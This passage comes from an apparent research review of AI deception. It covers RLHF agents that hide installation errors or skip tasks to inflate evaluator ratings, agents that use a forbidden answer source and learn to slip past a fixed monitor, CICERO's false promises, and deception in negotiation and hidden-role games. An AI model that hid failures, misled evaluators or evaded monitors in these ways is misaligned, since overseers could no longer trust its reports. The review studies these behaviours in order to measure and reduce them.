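Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's error against what it would have been under the best policy, not against what it was before the evaluator saw the log. Suppose the evaluator expects the agent to try CUDA with normal logging 70% of the time, try it with errors hidden 10% of the time, and stop 20% of the time. If half of all attempts succeed, the evaluator expects a return of 2.95 before seeing how the log ends. A silent log is four times as likely to come from stopping as from a hidden failure, so it lowers the estimate to −0.2. If the agent did hide a failure, the true return is −5, so the silent log has brought the estimate closer to the truth, though an error message would have made it exact.

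In terms of the return, this agent has only concealed how badly things went. But the evaluator's probability that the CUDA installation failed has dropped from 0.4 to 0.2, even though the installation did fail. RLHF uses only the judged return, whereas someone deciding whether to repair the computer would care about the failure.

Another of their examples is closer to misdirection on both counts. After installing Python, an agent can try to install NumPy, a numerical package. Success scores 5 and produces no message, while failure scores −1 and appears in the log. If half of attempts succeed, trying scores 2 on average, while not trying scores 0. But an evaluator who sees no message is 90% sure that NumPy installed quietly, so the evaluator's estimate averages 4.5 for an agent that never tries and 1.75 for one that does. RLHF therefore selects the agent that never tries. If the evaluator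 expected an attempt 18 times in 19, seeing no message raises the evaluator's estimate of that agent's score from about 1.9 to 4.5, when the true score is 0, and raises the estimated probability that NumPy is installed from 0.47 to 0.9.

These errors persist only while the evaluator doesn't know what the agent tends to do. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the judged return would equal the true return on average. An evaluator who knew that the agent always hid CUDA errors would read every silent log as a failure, and hiding would earn 3.0 instead of 4.5. Real evaluators can't know the policy that well, especially while training keeps changing it.

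### Deceptive without a model of the evaluator

The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require the policy to represent the evaluator, and in Lang and colleagues' experiments the policy clearly couldn't. They simulated the evaluator, learned one reward for each state, and calculated the best action from those rewards. The rewards already contained the evaluator's mistakes, so the policy could exploit them without any information about who had made them. The agent still started and stopped hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted.

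Training still favoured hiding CUDA errors because of how this affected the evaluator, since logging them would have been the better choice if the evaluator had been fully informed. Hiding them meets a functional definition of deception if "misleading" means leaving the evaluator with less accurate beliefs than the best policy would. Fallis and Lewis's measure compares the evaluator's belief with its earlier belief, so the answer depends on what the evaluator expected and on the question being asked. Sobel's comparison with other messages gives a clearer result, because the evaluator would have known for certain from an error message that CUDA had failed. The worked example doesn't meet the intentional definition, because the evaluator would not give a rating of −2 to either a known failure or an agent it knew had stopped.

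Deceptive inflation is also a loose functional definition, because the higher rating doesn't have to come from the overestimation. Lang and colleagues show this with four actions, *a* to *d*, where the evaluator can't tell the result of *a* from that of *b*, or *c* from *d*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is worth 5, *b* −20, *c* 4 and *d* 2, and that the evaluator considers the four results equally likely. The evaluator then rates anything that looks like *a* or *b* at −7.5, and anything that looks like *c* or *d* at 3. If choosing *d* produces *b* one time in a hundred, the policy chooses *c*, which the evaluator underestimates by 1. If *d* is instead worth 6, the rating for *c* rises to 5, and the evaluator overestimates it by 1. In both cases the policy chooses *c* because it never looks like *b*, but only the second case counts as deceptive inflation, even though the overestimation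 is a by-product.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

If developers knew what an evaluator believed, they could attribute each rating to the events the evaluator thought had happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, apply this to the robot hand. If an evaluator thinks the hand is holding the ball when the hand is only in front of it, a good rating shows that the evaluator values grasping. The robot should then receive reward for actually grasping the ball.

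Lang and colleagues show how much developers could learn this way even with perfect knowledge of the beliefs. Two return functions predict exactly the same choices if their difference, *G′*, apart from a constant, averages to zero under every belief the evaluator might form:

$$\sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G'(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

Two different ways of assigning value to an agent's behavior can fit an evaluator's ratings equally well. *When Your AIs Deceive You* defines the ambiguity as the set of differences between such assignments that some choice of rewards for states could produce. In its example of an agent installing CUDA, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had turned error messages off. If the evaluator thinks both cases equally likely, the ratings depend only on the average of their values. The true value of each is 10, but values of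 20 with messages off and 0 with messages on fit the ratings equally well, and an agent trained on those values would hide errors.

Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four test settings. A version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three of them, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because the return remained ambiguous. It failed in the worked CUDA example, where the agent kept hiding errors. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues prove that in such cases small mistakes in the belief model cause only small mistakes in the inferred return.

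All these tests used a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the researchers had specified. Real people don't hold a probability for every possible trajectory of a computer system. Lang and Forré therefore represent a belief by how strongly the person thinks certain features are present, such as "the hand is holding the ball". Since nobody has a full list of these features, they allow a broader model, provided it can express every set of values and ratings that the true one could. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is purely theoretical. Li and colleagues object that existing methods of this kind need beliefs specified by hand, which doesn't work for agents that use open-ended language.

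### Real evaluators and unseen tools

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured the errors of real people. Participants had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, and by 18.3 percentage points in programming.

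In Wen and colleagues' study, the evaluators could see all the text but didn't have time to check it. The trained models invented supporting evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. The study is strong evidence that people's judgements became less accurate, because the researchers asked for those judgements directly, but it is weaker evidence about why the behaviour was reinforced. In the programming task, the models were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which stood in for human checks, so a person's mistaken approval never reinforced a program.

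*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures how often an assistant makes explicitly positive claims, not whether listeners believe them. After RLHF, the share of cases with such a claim rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it was unknown. The second increase is larger, but some of the claims made in those cases may turn out to be correct.

Li and colleagues trained language-model agents to answer questions by searching, and gave them access to a forbidden source that contained the answers. Training rewarded task performance and did not penalize using the source. Three models used it in less than 1% of cases before this training and in at least 99.7% afterwards. The agents passed the answers off as ordinary search results in only 5.2% to 14.6% of cases, though Li and colleagues count all use of the source as deception. In the rest, the agents exploited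 the lack of checking without giving a false account of where the answers came from. Even the false accounts may have earned nothing extra if the reward depended only on the answer.

Li and colleagues have a second model, the monitor, read everything the agent did. Training rewards the monitor for accusations that a fixed verifier confirms and penalizes the agent for them. With this training, use of the forbidden source fell to 0.0% in all three models, and they answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the source. With a fixed monitor that only gave verdicts, use was between 37% and 100%, and agents learned to get past the monitor. The approach doesn't require modeling anyone's beliefs, but it needs a complete record of the agent's actions.

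None of these experiments tests whether a policy represents its evaluator. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the second, the two preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% of the time after training on the second. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

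The late version therefore acted on beliefs about its grader, which the policies in Lang and colleagues' experiments could not do. But it wasn't deceiving the grader, which according to the documents rewarded breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues varied what the model believed the grader rewards. A test for deceptive inflation in a policy that models its grader could instead vary what the policy believes the grader can see. One copy would learn that the grader reads every command, and the other that it reads only the final log. If the second copy hid more errors, its beliefs about what the grader sees would be part of the reason.

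## Language-model agents in negotiation and hidden-role games

English words already have accepted meanings, whereas the symbols that agents invent acquire meaning only through training. If a seller says that a small house is large, anyone who knows the house can tell that the statement is false without checking how the buyer responds. The false statement may not have misled the buyer, though, since the buyer may have ignored it.

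True statements can mislead too. In a sample conversation from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, a customer who wants a touchscreen asks about a laptop that doesn't have one. The support agent says the screen is responsive and feels intuitive, and the customer buys the laptop. Offers and promises are harder to judge because they are neither true nor false when the speaker makes them. We need to know what the speaker planned to do before we can call a promise a lie.

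Imitation is another possible explanation when a language model's behaviour looks deceptive. Language models learn from human text, so a model may make excuses or bluff because people do, without ever having been rewarded for it.

### Feigned interest in four books

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to negotiate in English. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player knows what the items are worth to itself but not to the other, and both score nothing if they fail to agree. A network first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Reinforcement learning then raised its score against a frozen copy of the imitator. Some agents also planned ahead by drafting ten messages, simulating five continuations of each, and sending the message with the best average result.

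Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. They report numerous cases of an agent pretending to want a worthless item so that it could concede the item later, but they give no count and print only one example. In it, the agent values only the two hats. It first offers a person the ball in return for everything else, including four books that are worth nothing to it. The person refuses, but accepts when the agent then asks for just the hats. The agent gets the maximum score of 10, and the person gets 6.

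The agent says nothing in its opening offer about what the books are worth to it, so the offer isn't a lie. It misled the person only if they took it as a sign that the agent wanted the books, and nobody asked them whether they did. An agent that requested only the hats from the start might have got the same deal. An experimenter could test this by replacing the first offer with one that reflects what the agent wants, then comparing how often people accept and what they think the agent values.

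The scores also don't show whether training reinforced feigned interest. Reinforcement learning without planning raised the agent's average score from 5.4 to 7.1 against an agent that had only learned to imitate. Against people, however, it scored 4.3, while the imitator scored 4.7. One reason is that the trained agents often repeated the same demand, which worked better on the imitator than on people. If training did reinforce feigned interest, it was because of how the imitator responded. The agent in the printed example also planned ahead, so its offer may have come from planning instead of training.

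Agents also sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer. This habit looked more like lying, and people found it frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had picked up a pattern in the human negotiations, where such openings usually come near the end and the other player rarely keeps bargaining. An agent can exploit that pattern without modeling its partner's beliefs.

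### What CICERO promised

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate in private messages, then reveal their orders at the same time, so nothing forces them to keep a promise. Meta's agent CICERO, announced in 2022, played it at a human level. Its developers described it as "largely honest and helpful" and said that it would never intentionally backstab an ally. They had trained it on a truthful subset of human messages and had also trained it to send messages that matched the actions it expected to take.

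Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey with the same short title as the 2025 survey discussed earlier. By their definition, a system deceives if it systematically leads others to believe false things because this serves some purpose besides accuracy. They state that this functional definition doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals.

Under Meta's training method, CICERO can make a promise honestly and still break it after a change of plan. Park and colleagues therefore looked for promises that were false from the start. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and later told Germany it was ready to attack. Because the plan with Germany came first, a change of mind can't explain the promise to England.

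Apart from the transcripts, the main evidence is that CICERO won this game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. England's belief is inferred from its messages. Park and colleagues don't report how often CICERO made such promises, although their definition requires deception to be systematic, and nobody replayed the game without the promise. The case is good evidence that CICERO made a false promise, but weaker evidence that the promise helped CICERO or that training favoured the promise because it misled England.

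In another game, CICERO explained a ten-minute outage by saying that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false regardless of how any listener interpreted it. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have increased a player's trust, but a system trained on human messages could easily produce it by imitation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) later confirmed that CICERO wins most games, but concluded that it had not mastered persuasion. The paper lists keeping words and actions consistent among the skills still needed to master Diplomacy, so CICERO may have broken some promises because its messages and plans were poorly coordinated.

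### Offers that are too good to be true

CICERO also provided a tool for detecting other players' lies. Its value function estimates each player's future reward from the state of the board and everyone's orders. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used it to examine proposals in which a sender asks a receiver to issue certain orders and promises orders of its own. They calculate three quantities:

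$$\text{Bait} = V_R(\text{follow}, \text{keep}) - V_R(\text{ignore}, \text{keep})$$
$$\text{Switch} = V_R(\text{follow}, \text{keep}) - V_R(\text{follow}, \text{break})$$
$$\text{Edge} = V_S(\text{follow}, \text{break}) - V_S(\text{ignore}, \text{break})$$

Here *V*<sub>R</sub> and *V*<sub>S</sub> are the estimated future rewards of the receiver and the sender. The first word in each bracket shows whether the receiver follows the proposal or issues its own orders, and the second shows whether the sender keeps its promise. Bait is what the receiver gains by accepting if the sender keeps its word. Switch is what the receiver loses if the sender breaks its word. Edge is what the sender gains from the receiver's acceptance if the sender breaks its word.

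Suppose that Austria asks Italy for help. Italy's position is worth 0.30 if both follow the proposal, 0.22 if only Austria does, and 0.12 if only Italy does. The bait is therefore 0.08 (0.30 − 0.22) and the switch is 0.18 (0.30 − 0.12). Austria's position is worth 0.35 if only Italy follows the proposal and 0.25 if neither does, so Austria's edge is 0.10 (0.35 − 0.25). If Italy would have issued the requested orders anyway, the bait and the edge would both be zero.

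A classifier combined these numbers with the text of each message. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages from games between human players, who had marked their own lies. Of the messages it flagged, 95% were lies, but it caught only 23.8% of the 80 lies in the sample. These figures correspond to 19 correct flags and one false alarm, so the 95% is based on only 20 messages. When a Llama 3.1 model judged the messages directly, it flagged 45.5% of them, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies.

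In the one false alarm, Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its promise. The three quantities measure a motive for deception, and players don't always act on one. Most of the lies the classifier missed contained no explicit proposal to evaluate.

In a larger set of games that included CICERO, reviewers confirmed 72.7% of the flagged messages by comparing promises with the sender's final orders. That comparison can't distinguish a lie from a later change of plan. The method uses counterfactuals that vary the players' orders, not what the receiver reads, so it isn't a counterfactual listener test. It assumes the receiver follows the proposal and doesn't measure whether the receiver believed it.

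### Measuring what a buyer believes

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who wrote the laptop example, put the listener's beliefs at the centre of their measure. They describe the world as a list of facts, each true or false. For every fact, a speaker can tell the truth, lie, or leave it out. Their listener assumes that any stated fact is true with probability 1 − ε. If it gave a fact probability *b* before the speaker asserted it, its new probability is

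$$b' = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,b}{(1-\varepsilon)\,b + \varepsilon\,(1-b)}$$

They call this update naive because the listener trusts every speaker equally and doesn't consider what the speaker has to gain. The listener doesn't change the probabilities of facts the speaker leaves out.

Belief misalignment is the change in the listener's total error, divided by the number of messages *n* from the speaker:

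$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\right)$$

The list φ contains 1 for each true fact and 0 for each false one. The listener's probabilities before and after the conversation are *b*<sub>0</sub> and *b*<sub>n</sub>, and the double bars denote the sum of the differences. A positive score means that the listener was further from the truth after the conversation than before it, so the measure distinguishes misdirection from concealment.

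One of their tasks concerns a small house in a noisy neighbourhood, with a garage and a basement but no backyard. Suppose a buyer starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of the five features, which gives a total error of 2.5, and that ε is 0.1. The seller sends two messages, saying that the house is large and the neighbourhood is quiet. Both probabilities rise to 0.9, the total error rises to 3.3, and the score is (3.3 − 2.5) / 2 = 0.4. If the seller instead lies about the size and tells the truth about the garage, the two changes cancel and the score is zero, even though a buyer who cares only about size has been misled.

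In their experiments, Abdulhai and colleagues asked a language model for its best guess about what the listener believed after each message, instead of calculating beliefs with the naive formula. These guesses can be odd. In one printed example, a charity worker describes a planned community kitchen to a donor at length and leaves out unflattering facts about the charity's staff and record. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the donor's false beliefs to these omissions, but the donor was already wrong about both omitted facts at the start. The score rose because the model guessed that the donor had also come to believe that the charity had high administrative costs and that there would be no kitchen, even though the worker had told the truth about the kitchen throughout.

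### What the scores mean

The other tasks were advising a patient on nutrition, raising money for the charity, and playing Lewis and colleagues' bargaining game. Eight models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, played the speakers. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated with belief misalignment at 0.79, compared with 0.74 for a measure of how much beliefs changed in any direction and 0.61 for a count of false statements. The measure therefore matches people's impressions of deception, but the raters weren't the listeners, so their ratings don't confirm that the estimated beliefs were right.

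Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceived in about 26% of turns without instructions to do so. That figure matches the average rate at which a language model judged messages to be deceptive, which ranged from 12% in the nutrition task to 40% in the bargaining game. This measure is different from belief misalignment, which isn't a rate and has published values on a scale from 0 to 1.

The meaning of a published score depends on how it was scaled. In the house task, the original scores generally ran from about −1 to 0.5. If the researchers rescaled that range linearly to 0 to 1, a published score of 0.67 means no net change in the buyer's error. The average for the task was 0.42, which would mean that sellers, on average, left buyers better informed than before.

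Models tuned to follow instructions, including with RLHF, did not score consistently higher or lower than untuned ones. Tuning raised the larger Llama 3.1 model's score in the house task from 0.20 to 0.67, but lowered the smaller model's score in the nutrition task from 0.44 to 0.13. Instructions to deceive also had mixed effects. The larger tuned model's score fell from 0.68 to 0.47 when the researchers told it to lie about the house, and rose to 0.75 when they told it to be honest. They suggest that safety training overrides instructions to lie. Buyers may also have found the lies less convincing, or the estimates of buyers' beliefs may be unreliable.

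They then used reinforcement learning to make a small Llama model less deceptive in the house task by penalizing belief misalignment. This is roughly Bayesian belief manipulation with the sign reversed. The trained model scored 0.11, 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49. If the scores were rescaled linearly, both would mean that buyers became better informed, with the trained seller informing them much more. The trained model's average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though rewards varied widely between dialogues.

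Abdulhai and colleagues also trained the small model for task reward alone, with no penalty for deception, which bears more directly on learned misdirection. Its misalignment was 0.44, almost the same as the untrained model's 0.42. But its task reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so the training hadn't taught it to sell houses better, honestly or dishonestly.

### A buyer who distrusts sellers

The same sentence can get a very different score with a different listener. The house is small, and the table shows the probability that buyers who started at 0.5 assign to it being large.

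| Buyer's assumption about sellers | Seller says it is large | Seller says it is small |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Tell the truth 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tell the truth 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The second buyer learns nothing from either statement. The third believes the opposite of every claim, so the lie leaves this buyer better informed and the truth misleads them. Calling the small house large is a lie in all three cases, but it misdirects only the first buyer.

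Real scepticism is usually less symmetrical. A buyer might assume that sellers always call a large house large and call a small one large 80% of the time. The seller's claim that a house is large then raises the buyer's probability from 0.50 to about 0.56. If the house is actually small, the claim still misleads this buyer, but much less than it would a naive one. If the seller admits that the house is small, the buyer fully believes it.

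A sceptical buyer may also draw conclusions from silence. Suppose that half of all houses have garages, and sellers mention a garage 90% of the time when there is one and never otherwise. When a seller doesn't mention a garage, the probability that there is one drops from 0.50 to 0.09. A naive buyer would stay at 0.50, so the seller's silence may reveal the lack of a garage to a sceptical buyer while hiding it from a naive one.

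Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptical listener could make their measure understate deception. This is a flaw if the aim is to catch attempts to deceive, and counting falsehoods avoids it by including lies that fail. But a study of what a reward reinforced should use the listener from training, because a lie that this listener ignored earned nothing through its beliefs. Their listeners had no instructions to suspect anyone, so the training results might not carry over to sceptical buyers.

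### Among Us and Avalon

Much of the recent evidence comes from hidden-role games. In Among Us, a few impostors secretly kill crewmates, who try to finish a set of tasks and can vote to eject a suspect. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) uses a text version of the game. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a version built in the video game Minecraft, where agents move around and see one another.

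In Avalon, good players try to complete missions while a hidden evil minority sabotages them. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) had agents play the game repeatedly, with memory of earlier games. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified version to create a collection of deceptive and honest dialogue.

| Study | Games | What the deceivers were told | What was recorded about listeners |
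|---|---|---|---|
| Milkowski and Weninger | 1,100 of Among Us | Role, goal and rules | Votes |
| Ahn and colleagues | 192 and 1,152 of Among Us | Role and rules, plus deception tactics in half of the first set | Mainly votes and wins |
| Ellawela | 188 of Avalon | Role and rules | Choice of teammates, and descriptions after the game |
| Saad and colleagues | 250 of Avalon | A tactic for each message | Suspicions and beliefs after each round |

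None of these studies used rewards to train the deceptive agents. The agents' roles gave them a reason to mislead others, but any ability to deceive came from earlier training or the prompt.

Milkowski and Weninger found that impostors played by Llama 3.2 mostly made vague statements and rarely told outright lies. The impostors were more evasive under pressure, but evasiveness was not reliably linked to winning. A vague answer may only conceal information from crewmates. The agents also wrote down their reasoning at each step, so an experimenter could compare their suspicions before and after an impostor speaks.

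In the first set of matches by Ahn and colleagues, impostors given deception tactics with worked examples did not win significantly more often than those given only the rules and their role. Of the 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour that a language model labelled, killing without witnesses (0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41) correlated most strongly with winning. The correlation for inventing an alibi was −0.02. Since impostors win mainly by killing crewmates, the rules nearly guarantee some of this pattern. Killing out of sight also exploits partial observability and needn't give anyone a false belief.

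Pretending to do a crewmate's task is a better candidate for misdirection. It had no clear link to winning in the first set. In the second, the three most successful of six models did it 12.6 times per game, while the three least successful did it 1.9 times. Ahn and colleagues recognise that, with only six models, general skill at the game could explain the difference.

Wins are particularly weak evidence of what players believed in these games. Crewmates won 98 of the 192 matches in the first set by finishing their tasks, and only seven by voting out both impostors. But in half of the 192 matches, crewmates kept a written estimate of every player's role and updated it at each step. Comparing those estimates before and after an impostor pretended to do a task would show whether the pretense made the impostor look innocent.

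Ellawela studied evil players that let early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones. Agents based on GPT-5.1 did this in 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort. With low effort, they did it in 27 of 76 other five-player games and in none of six further games.

Whether a successful mission misleads the other players depends on what they expect. Suppose a good player goes on a two-person mission with a partner who is equally likely to be good or evil. If the good player expects evil players to let the first mission succeed 36% of the time, success lowers the probability they assign to the partner being evil from 0.50 to 0.26. If they expect 75%, the probability falls only to 0.43. If they expect evil players always to let the first mission succeed, the probability stays at 0.50, and letting the mission succeed only conceals the partner's role.

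Players with better reputations joined 46% more mission teams, but reputation came from descriptions that agents wrote after each game, when they knew everyone's role. These descriptions don't show whether an evil player seemed trustworthy during the game.

Saad and colleagues come closest to recording beliefs. After each round, an investigator that doesn't know the roles rates its suspicion of every other player on a five-point scale. It also records what it thinks each player believes and, for strong suspects, what it thinks they want others to believe. The investigator identified both evil players by the end of 93.2% of games. The collection is useful for training detectors, and a small model trained on it matched Claude Opus 5.5 on 25 new games.

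The study provides much less evidence about why agents deceive. The researchers assigned each speaker a tactic, such as gaslighting or cherry-picking, and a program had fixed the teams and mission results before any dialogue existed, so a lie could change the investigator's suspicions but could not benefit the liar. One could still run a counterfactual listener test by replacing a lie with a truthful message and having the investigator rate the players again.

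### Training agents to speak and listen

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) used reward to shape what agents say in a game resembling Among Us, played on a grid of rooms. Agents learn to listen by predicting the impostor's identity from the discussion, and learn to speak by earning reward for how their messages influence others. A crewmate's reward rises when its message leads the other crewmates to assign a higher probability to the true impostor. Crewmates trained this way won about twice as often as those trained with standard reinforcement learning.

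Here the listeners' beliefs are part of the training, so positive listening is easy to check. These beliefs are also needed to test for misdirection. An experimenter could compare the probability that crewmates assign to the true impostor before it speaks, after it speaks, and when a harmless sentence replaces its message.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) used rewards to train language models to work out hidden information (social reading) and sway group decisions (social influence). Its training environment records both hidden and public information, and can reward a particular player, role or side.

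A reward for influence could teach an impostor to lie, but it could equally teach the impostor to gain trust by accurately accusing its fellow impostor. One could test whether training favoured the lies because crewmates believed them by training a second impostor against crewmates that receive its messages with the claims about roles and whereabouts removed. If the second impostor makes just as many false claims as the first, their effect on the crewmates can't be why training favoured them.
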